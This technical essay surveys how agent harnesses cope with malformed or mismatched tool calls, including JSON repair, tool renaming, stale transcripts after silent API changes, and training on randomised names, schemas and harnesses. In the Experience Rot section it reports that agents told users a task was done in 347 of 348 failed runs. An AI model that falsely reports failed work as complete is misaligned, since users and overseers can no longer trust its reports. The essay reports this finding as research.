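In *fix*, a change to Docker's agent, the developer trungutt (2026) examined 53 calls to the agent's file-editing tool and found malformed JSON in 11 (21%). Most of these had one extra brace or bracket near the end. The tool takes a list of edits, as Pi's does, and the mistakes came at about the same point as Opus 4.8's invented fields, after a long text inside nested JSON. This is further evidence that such lists are hard to close correctly, but with only 53 calls, the true error rate could be anywhere from about 12% to 33%.

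The repair is deliberately narrow. When the JSON parser reports an error, the harness removes the character where parsing failed if it matches a known mistake. It does this up to three times. Anything else still produces an error message for the model.

Broken JSON usually leaves little doubt about what the model meant. Valid JSON that doesn't fit the schema can be harder to interpret, as these invented examples show:

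| The model writes | The harness | What could go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| `path` for `file_path` | Accepts both names | Very little, if the tool has only one path |
| The text `"false"` for the value `false` | Converts the type | A careless conversion treats any text as true |
| An extra `requireUnique: true` | Drops the field | Nothing, if the tool already refuses several matches |
| An extra `dry_run: true` | Drops the field | The tool makes a change that the model only wanted to preview |

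In the last case, an error message would be safer than a repair. With a repair, the harness would run the wrong call, and nothing would prompt the model to check the result.

Repairs can also hide how often a model makes mistakes, as Claude Code's mostly silent repairs do. In May 2026, trungutt extended the repairs to other tools after seeing open-weight models such as DeepSeek, Qwen and GLM make the same few mistakes with lists. The harness still tries the original call first and repairs it only if it fails. It then logs the tool and the type of repair so developers can compare error rates between models.

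### Renaming tools to suit the model

Instead of correcting a model that keeps writing the wrong name, a harness can adopt the name the model would have chosen. *Don't Adapt Small Language Models for Tools* does this with a method called PA-Tool. The researchers give the model a description of a tool and have it suggest a name 32 times. For each suggestion $s_i$, they count how many of the others are similar:

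$$\phi(s_i) = \sum_{j \neq i} \mathbf{1}\left[d(s_i, s_j) \leq 0.2\,\ell\right].$$

Here $d$ is the number of single-character changes needed to turn one name into the other, and $\ell$ is the length of the longest suggestion. If $\ell$ is 20, two names count as similar when they are at most four changes apart. The name with the highest count becomes the tool's new name, and the harness translates it back when the model makes a call. The method renames arguments the same way.

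With the new names, Llama 3.1-8B chose the right tool 68.6% of the time on RoTBench, up from 58.1% with the old ones. On MetaTool, its calls to tools that don't exist fell by 80%. The benefit was much smaller in longer customer service tasks, where the model's completion rate rose from 9.7% to 11.1%. Larger models generally gained less, though GPT-4.1 mini improved by 12 points on tasks that needed several tools.

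It's less clear that the names work because they are familiar to a particular model. Many of the original names were obscure. `Figlet`, for example, became `ascii_converter`, and people shown both sets preferred the new names about five times as often as the old. When two annotators chose clearer names by hand, Llama 3.1-8B gained an average of about 8 points on MetaTool, nearly as much as the 9 it gained with its own names. On the one task type with a reported figure, names suggested by a Qwen model also helped it almost as much as its own. The smaller Llama 3.2-3B gained less than 3 points with the hand-picked names and almost 10 with its own, so familiarity may matter more for weaker models.

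Renaming can't fix a schema whose structure is the problem, such as the nested merged tools that Liu and colleagues tested.

### Taking over another model's conversation

A model can also copy the tool calls it sees earlier in the transcript. Suppose a user starts a Cursor session with a GPT model and switches to Claude halfway through. Cursor replaces the patch tool with a string-replacement tool, but the conversation is still full of patches, so Claude may try to call the patch tool even though it is no longer available.

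Heule and Katz explain that when a user switches models mid-conversation, Cursor tells the new model it is taking over from another one and steers it away from tools that appear only in the history. Cursor has also tried replacing the history with a summary, which makes the first response after the switch cheaper but can lose important details in a complex task. A subagent is a separate agent that starts with an empty history, so it doesn't see the old calls. Cursor generally recommends keeping one model for the whole conversation. Heule and Katz don't report how often models call the wrong tools after a switch or how much the instructions help.

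Starting a new session is a simple way to tell whether a model copied a habit from the transcript or learned it in training. A copied habit should disappear, while a trained one can reappear in the first call. Opus 4.8 may have invented fields only because both causes were present, since the invented fields appeared only in longer sessions and only with newer models.

### When a tool changes without notice

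An agent's own earlier calls can also mislead it. In *Experience Rot*, Xu, Yin and colleagues (2026) built a small calendar, task list and mail client, each in two versions that differed in one detail. For example, the calendar's field for participants was `attendees` in one version and `guests` in the other. Six models completed one task and then a similar one, sometimes after the service had silently switched versions. The service still accepted calls in the old form but ignored fields that weren't in the new version, so an event sent with `attendees` after a switch to `guests` was stored without participants.

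The shares of final tasks that the agents completed correctly were:

| Documentation | No earlier task | Earlier task on the same version | Earlier task on the other version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 88–100% | 100% | 26–49% |
| Incomplete | 63% | 100% | 23% |

Every change ran in both directions, so a trained preference for `attendees` or `guests` can't explain the gap between the last two columns. Both columns used the same models, and only the transcript differed. Even when the current tool definition listed `guests`, agents that had used `attendees` before succeeded only 49% of the time. In 347 of 348 failed runs with complete documentation, they told the user the task was done.

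The study also suggests that the models assumed by default that January was month 1. With incomplete documentation and no earlier task, they always succeeded when that was correct, but only 40% of the time when January was month 0. After an earlier task on the same version, they succeeded with either numbering. A transcript can therefore override a model's default, which is useful when the transcript is right. In these runs, however, the earlier request had stated the rule, so an example call alone might not be enough.

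Moving outdated experience from the conversation to the agent's notes or saved scripts reduced the drop in success from 53 points to between 20 and 30. Between 60% and 73% of the memory files still recorded the old field or value. A summary made when a user switches models could preserve outdated calls in the same way.

Agents with outdated experience succeeded 46% of the time when they had complete documentation but no added announcement or instruction. Announcing the update raised their success rate only to 50%. An instruction in the system prompt to check the documentation lowered it to 29%, but the same instruction next to the user's request raised it to 99%. That instruction barely helped when the documentation didn't contain the answer.

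Having the agent read back what the service had stored was more dependable, succeeding 91% of the time when the documentation was complete and 69% when it wasn't, but it took more than twice as many model calls as a run with up-to-date experience. When the service automatically returned the stored record after every change, success rose from 45% to 79% with fewer extra calls.

Strict mode should also block `attendees` once the schema lists only `guests`, though Xu and colleagues didn't test it. Strict mode couldn't help when the meaning of 1 changed from highest priority to lowest, because both numbers remain valid.

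The services were small and artificial, and the models didn't include the strongest ones from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. Qwen3.8-Flash checked the result after every change and nearly always recovered, while three other models never checked when the documentation was complete.

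## Does training on varied formats remove the dependence?

If tool names and schemas change between training tasks while the tools' functions stay the same, a model can no longer earn the reward by memorising names. Suppose each prompt lists five tools whose names are new random strings. A model that ignores the descriptions picks the right tool about one time in five, while a model that reads them can be right every time, so training favours reading the descriptions.

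Roboticists call this approach domain randomisation. They vary friction, weight and surface textures in a simulator so that real conditions are likely to fall within the range the robot trained on. The approach may fail outside that range, because a model that has seen one action named `click`, `press` and `tap` may only have memorised three names. *One Task, Many Interfaces* argues that varied training often widens the dependence from one interface to the set of interfaces used in training. A fair test therefore has to use changes that were absent from training.

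### Replacing names with random strings

Function masking, introduced by Lin, Wen and colleagues (2024), in *Hammer*, varies only the names and default values. Lin and colleagues noticed that small models reuse what they learned about a familiar name. A model that has practised `timeout` as a number of seconds may keep writing `10` when a new tool expects the text `"10s"`. To prevent this, they change each training example in four steps:

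1. Replace every tool's name with a random string.
2. Replace every argument's name in the same way.
3. Randomise the default values and state them in the arguments' descriptions.
4. Make the same replacements in the correct answer.

Masking might rename a weather tool `xk3f(q8, zt)`, so the model could tell only from the description that it returns a forecast. The names are masked only during training, so the finished model sees the real ones.

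The closest comparison is with xLAM-7B, which was trained without masking but shares a base model and about 60,000 training examples with one of the masked models. On average over five tests, the masked model scored 74.9 and xLAM-7B scored 67.7 on a measure that requires both the right tool and the right arguments. The masked model led by 83.4 to 57.5 on one test but trailed by about 5 points on both parts of another, API-Bank. Lin and colleagues also trained the masked model on 7,500 examples in which no tool fits the request, so masking may not explain the whole difference.

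They also varied the share of masked examples while training a small Qwen model on one benchmark. More masking slowed learning on that benchmark but improved results on API-Bank, which the model hadn't trained on.

### Varying more than the names

Masking leaves other cues in place, such as a tool's position in the list or a second tool that looks similar. In *AgentRobustBench*, Zhou, Yuan and colleagues (2026) varied several of these cues during reinforcement learning. They started from ToolRL, a public training recipe that rewards Qwen2.5-3B for choosing the right tool and arguments, and replaced its roughly 4,000 examples with altered ones. The result, ToolRL-DR, has 16 kinds of alteration. Four add typos or reword the request or the descriptions, six add a duplicate or similar tool, and six add misleading information about cost and speed, such as giving a worse tool a name ending in `_Fast`.

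On altered versions of 199 tasks, accuracy rose from 40.4% with ordinary ToolRL to 46.3%. Accuracy on the original tasks was 63.8% before the change and 64.3% after, but 199 tasks are too few to rule out a loss of several points.

Zhou and colleagues excluded runtime errors, such as timeouts, from training. After training, the accuracy lost to these errors still fell from 32 points to 23, and the number of failed tasks fell from 808 to 702. The paper's percentages imply that the model gave up without a second call about 140 fewer times and made a wrong second call about 34 more times. The model had become more persistent, but this doesn't show that it had become better at reading unfamiliar tools.

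A second experiment is more relevant to format lock-in. The researchers left misleading cost and speed information out of training, then tested the model on tasks that included it. Accuracy rose from 18.8% to 23.0%, compared with 30.3% when a training set of the same size included such examples. The model therefore improved a little over a third as much without practising this kind of change as it did with practice.

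### Penalising a change of mind

ToolRL-DR scores each altered example on its own, so nothing in the training compares the model's choices across two versions of the same task. *One Task, Many Interfaces* adds this comparison in a method called Cross-Interface Policy Regularization, or CIPR:

1. Give every tool and argument a neutral name, so that `forecast(city, date)` becomes `function_01(arg_01, arg_02)`.
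2. Make a copy of the tool list in which every tool also has a worse twin, such as one marked as deprecated or slower.
3. Rename and shuffle the tools in the copy.
4. Penalise the model if it chooses differently with the two lists.

The program that makes the copy records which tools correspond. Let $p(a)$ be the probability that the model calls tool $a$ from the first list, and $p'(a)$ the probability that it calls the corresponding tool from the copy. Calling no tool counts as one of the options. The penalty is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two sets of probabilities:

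$$D(p' \,\|\, p) = \sum_a p'(a)\log\frac{p'(a)}{p(a)}.$$

It is zero when the model treats both lists alike. Suppose the model gives the right tool 90% and another tool 10% with the first list, but 60% and 40% with the copy. The penalty is then

$$0.6\,\ln\frac{0.6}{0.9} + 0.4\,\ln\frac{0.4}{0.1} \approx 0.31.$$

An ordinary reward could miss this difference, because the model might happen to make the right call both times.

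CIPR calculates the penalty in two ways. For $D_{\text{fixed}}$, it keeps one of the model's responses and changes only the tool names in the prompt and the response. For $D_{\text{new}}$, the model writes new responses to each list, twins included, and CIPR compares its average choices. The full objective is

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{task}} + \lambda_1 D_{\text{fixed}} + \lambda_2 D_{\text{new}},$$

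where $\mathcal{L}_{\text{task}}$ is the ordinary training loss and the two $\lambda$ values set the weight of each penalty. The ordinary loss remains essential, since a model that always chose the same wrong tool would be perfectly consistent.

Unlike masking, CIPR also hides the real names after training. A small adapter gives the model neutral names and translates its calls back.

The researchers tested this on 2,501 single-turn tasks from the function-calling benchmark BFCL, with 13 kinds of alteration not used in training. Seven kinds add typos or distracting tools. The other six give a tool's familiar name to a slower or more expensive equivalent and a new name to the better tool. "Varied lists" in the table means training on the same altered lists as CIPR but without its consistency penalty.

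| Training | Qwen2.5-3B, original | Qwen2.5-3B, altered | Qwen3.5-4B, original | Qwen3.5-4B, altered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.7% | 33.9% | 84.2% | 73.9% |
| ToolRL | 73.3% | 40.6% | 84.8% | 76.4% |
| ToolRL, adapter added afterwards | 70.7% | 49.5% | 84.6% | 73.4% |
| ToolRL with varied lists and adapter | 74.0% | 54.2% | 84.8% | 79.7% |
| CIPR | 74.9% | 56.1% | 85.0% | 80.7% |

CIPR has the best score in every column, but the consistency penalty itself adds only 1 to 2 points on the altered tasks. For Qwen2.5-3B, more than half of the gain over ToolRL comes from hiding the names, which needs no extra training. The newer Qwen3.5-4B did worse with hidden names until it had trained with them.

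Some of the altered tests also resemble the training. A twin described as slower is close to the tests in which the familiar name belongs to a slower tool. In the version of these tests where the request states no preference, CIPR raised Qwen2.5-3B's accuracy by about 14 points for speed but only 4 for cost, compared with ToolRL plus the adapter. (For Qwen3.5-4B, the gains were similar, at about 23 and 19 points.)

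The CIPR-trained Qwen2.5-3B still depended on tool names. When the researchers removed the adapter and showed it the original names, it solved 28.7% of the cost and speed tests that required choosing the better tool, compared with 29.6% for ToolRL. With neutral names, the CIPR model had solved 60.5%.

CIPR did more for AgentLM, the family of fine-tuned models whose shopping scores fell sharply when Gu and colleagues renamed the actions. The 7-billion-parameter version fell from 78.9 to 5.5 when `search` and `click` became `find` and `press`. After training with CIPR, it scored 76.0 with the new names shown directly to the model. But the released model already reached 75.7 with the adapter, so a harness builder could have recovered most of the loss without training. When the researchers swapped the two names, so that each suggested the other action, both models scored zero without the adapter.

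### Training on several schemas

Liu and colleagues varied the structure of the calls as well as the names. They trained Qwen3-4B on 2,000 requests, using either the native schema alone, with one tool per function, or a mixture of seven schemas that included the native one. They did this with both supervised fine-tuning (SFT) and reinforcement learning (RL). The success rates for four of the schemas were:

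| Schema at test time | Untrained | SFT, native only | SFT, mixture | RL, native only | RL, mixture |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Native | 77% | 79% | 69% | 82% | 81% |
| One merged tool | 36% | 47% | 70% | 47% | 79% |
| Transactions | 28% | 18% | 51% | 30% | 62% |
| Schema discovery | 7% | 2% | 74% | 13% | 75% |

Training only on the native schema did little to improve scores on the others. Training on the mixture raised scores on all three difficult schemas by a wide margin. Compared with native-only training, it lowered the native score by only 1 point with reinforcement learning and by 10 points with supervised fine-tuning. The supervised result varied widely, however, with native scores from 42% to 84% across four repeats.

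How well reinforcement learning worked depended on how the researchers set it up. Many recipes penalise a model for moving too far from where it started. In runs with an earlier mixture of six schemas, even a weak penalty cut the score with schema discovery from 75% to 25%.

The strictness of the training environment also mattered, which bears on Ronacher's suspicion that a forgiving harness lets malformed calls persist. In one set of runs, the model practised only transactions. When the environment rejected invalid calls, the model solved 49% of the tasks with schema discovery, which it had never practised. When the environment instead ran invalid calls as the actions they seemed to express, the model solved only 8%. It solved 11% when the environment rejected invalid calls but the reward counted only complete success, and so no longer penalised protocol violations. Each result comes from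 a single run and needs repeating, but they fit the earlier point that a rejected call discourages an error only if it lowers the score.

To see how far the benefit extends, Liu and colleagues fine-tuned another copy on seven changes to the schema and tested it on these and others. It improved by 14.6 points on the trained changes, by 8.8 on new combinations of them, and by 11.2 on a more extreme version of one. On two groups of changes that worked in new ways, it got 2.4 points worse on one and 1.2 points better on the other.

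The reinforcement learning model showed the same limit on four existing benchmarks whose tools the researchers had rewritten. It gained an average of 3 points with the schemas from its training and 0.3 points with the others. The other schemas left plenty of room for improvement, since grouping BFCL's functions into one tool per class had lowered the untrained model's score by 30 points. Training recovered only 1 of those points.

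### What each study held out

CIPR's gains on unfamiliar alterations and the failure of Liu and colleagues' training to reach new kinds of schema look contradictory, but the tests were different:

| Study | Varied in training | Held out | Result with the held-out changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhou and colleagues | Wording, duplicate tools | Misleading cost and speed | 18.8% → 23.0% |
| *One Task, Many Interfaces*, Qwen2.5-3B | Names, order, worse twins | Typos, distractors, cost and speed | 40.6% → 56.1% |
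| Liu and colleagues, fine-tuning | Seven changes to schemas | New combinations | +8.8 points |
| Liu and colleagues, fine-tuning | Seven changes to schemas | New kinds of change | −2.4 and +1.2 points |

In all of CIPR's tests, every function still has its own tool and calls keep their usual structure, so the model only has to choose the right tool from a list. CIPR's penalty acts on that choice. It does not act on arguments, and among calls to the right tool, the rate of argument errors hardly changed (12.1% with ToolRL and 11.6% with CIPR). Liu and colleagues' new kinds of change require the model to write its calls differently. Kim and colleagues' results showed that a model that handles renamed tools can still fail with merged ones.

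The results suggest that training on varied formats removes dependence on the features that were varied and on closely related ones. Most harnesses give each function its own tool, so a developer might cover much of what users encounter with a modest set of variations. A harness whose call format is unlike any in training would still be a problem.

### Training across whole harnesses

Developers of open-weight coding models train them in varied harnesses as well as on varied schemas. A harness also sets the system prompt, the layout of the conversation and the point at which the agent stops, and a model can come to rely on any of these. The *KAT-Coder-V2.5 Technical Report* (2026), on a model from the Chinese company Kuaishou, describes models that do worse when the history appears in another order, or that fail to plan when a harness doesn't prompt them to reflect. The report's remedy is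 reinforcement learning in diverse harnesses, and it says the number of harnesses matters less than whether they differ in useful ways.

*MiMo-V2.6* (2026), the report on a model from Xiaomi, argues that popular harnesses such as Codex suit reinforcement learning poorly because they surround the model with safeguards, fixed workflows and long instructions. Xiaomi instead built a set of "mini-harnesses" from one simple agent loop, with different configurations for coding, general, visual and security tasks. This makes it easier to tell which part of a harness affects the model.

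The *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026) describes two coding models whose supervised fine-tuning included 1.3 billion tokens of transcripts from harnesses other than the developer's own, such as OpenHands, OpenCode and mini-SWE-agent, with their quirks left in. The report credits this variety with better generalisation in internal evaluations. Reinforcement learning then used only the developer's production harness, which could bring back some of the dependence that the varied transcripts were meant to prevent.

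Moonshot AI seems to have moved towards more variety in its training harnesses. Schmid (2026) writes in *How Kimi, Cursor, and Chroma Train Agentic Models with RL* that Moonshot trained Kimi K2.5 and Cursor trained Composer 2 inside their own production harnesses. Moonshot varied the harness configuration when training the later Kimi K3, according to *Multi-Harness Reinforcement Learning for Coding Agents* (2026).

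That study also examines a choice that arises only with several harnesses. Reinforcement learning often judges an attempt against other attempts at the same task, using

$$A = \frac{r - \mu}{\sigma},$$

where $r$ is the attempt's reward, and $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of the group. Suppose a model solves a task in three of four attempts in one harness and one of four in another. If each harness forms its own group, a success gets $A \approx 0.58$ in the easier harness and $1.73$ in the harder one. If all eight attempts form one group, every success gets $1$. Separate groups therefore put more weight on rare successes in an awkward harness. *HarnessBandit* (2026) addresses a related choice, how much training each harness should get. It favours harnesses whose results give the model something to learn and whose updates would also help in the others.

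Training on a fixed mixture of harnesses may not be the best way to use them. *Harness-S* (2026) trains a model in one base harness and uses variants of that harness to find solutions when the model fails. The trained model did better in Claude Code and in the open-source agent OpenClaw than one trained on a fixed mixture. It still scored lower in both than in its base harness, either because some dependence remained or because those harnesses suited the tasks less well.

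*Training the Whole Agent, Not Just the Model* (2026) takes the opposite approach, changing the harness along with a 9-billion-parameter model during training. It keeps new tools and automatic checks if they help the model solve more tasks or give it more tasks it can learn from. This beat ordinary reinforcement learning by 9.8 points on SWE-bench Verified, but removing the new tools and checks afterwards lowered scores by up to 7.7 points on the study's benchmarks. The drop reflects both lock-in and the loss of whatever direct help the tools gave.

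Open-source software has made it easier to train in existing harnesses. A proxy between the harness and the model passes requests to the model in training and records the exchange for the training program, so the harness needs little or no change. FineEnvs' *The ultimate guide to multi-harness RL* covers this kind of training for open models in harnesses such as Claude Code and Codex. OpenEnv's *Coding Agent Training with TRL (Pi)* does the same with Pi, which still controls its own tools, context and stopping point. A proxy doesn't remove every difficulty. A commenter on Hugging Face asked how OpenForgeRL, an earlier proxy, assigns credit to individual steps when a harness batches its tool calls and keeps its own state between turns.

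### The cost in the format most users have

On short function-calling tasks, training on varied formats seems to do little harm to a model's performance in its usual format. CIPR and ToolRL-DR matched or slightly exceeded ordinary ToolRL on the original tools, and reinforcement learning on mixed schemas came within 1 point of native-only training. When Zhou and colleagues left about half of the examples unaltered, accuracy on altered tasks was almost the same (46.1% instead of 46.3%). A developer may therefore not have to give up much training in the main format.

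Longer tasks give more reason for concern. In τ²-bench, an agent handles customer requests over many turns with a simulated customer. These are the scores of Qwen3.5-4B with unaltered tools:

| Training | Airline | Retail |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76.0 | 65.3 |
| ToolRL | 76.0 | 66.7 |
| ToolRL with varied lists and adapter | 74.0 | 58.1 |
| CIPR | 68.0 | 57.3 |

The margins of error are 12 to 14 points for the airline tasks and 4 to 11 for retail, so the true losses could be much smaller or larger. The neutral names might also cause part of the loss, because they make a long conversation harder to follow. After Liu and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B on mixed schemas, its score with native tools fell from 17% to about 7% on MCP-Atlas but rose by 8 to 12 points on τ²-bench, where the trained model also played the customer. Neither result gives a reliable estimate of how much performance a frontier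 model would lose.

The function-calling studies also leave out code edits. *One Task, Many Interfaces* notes that its method requires identifying which actions are equivalent, which is harder for code edits than for a list of tools. Supervised fine-tuning would be simpler to adapt, because a script can write the same change as a string replacement, a unified diff or a V4A patch. A developer could then rotate through some of these formats in training and test on one that was left out.

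For a company whose customers all use its own harness, even a small drawback may outweigh the benefit of training on varied formats. Open-weight models have no single harness, but their users can instead use harness adapters, described in Hugging Face's *Introducing harness adapters* (2026). A harness adapter is a small set of extra weights that fits a model to one harness and leaves the original weights unchanged. Burtenshaw and Younes B (2026), in *Harness Adapters for All, Now!*, trained adapters for the open-weight model Inkling 2 Mini in six harnesses, because a model with little practice in a harness can waste time learning its tools by trial and error. Adapters leave the dependence in place but make it easier to change, although an adapter may need retraining when its harness gets new tools.
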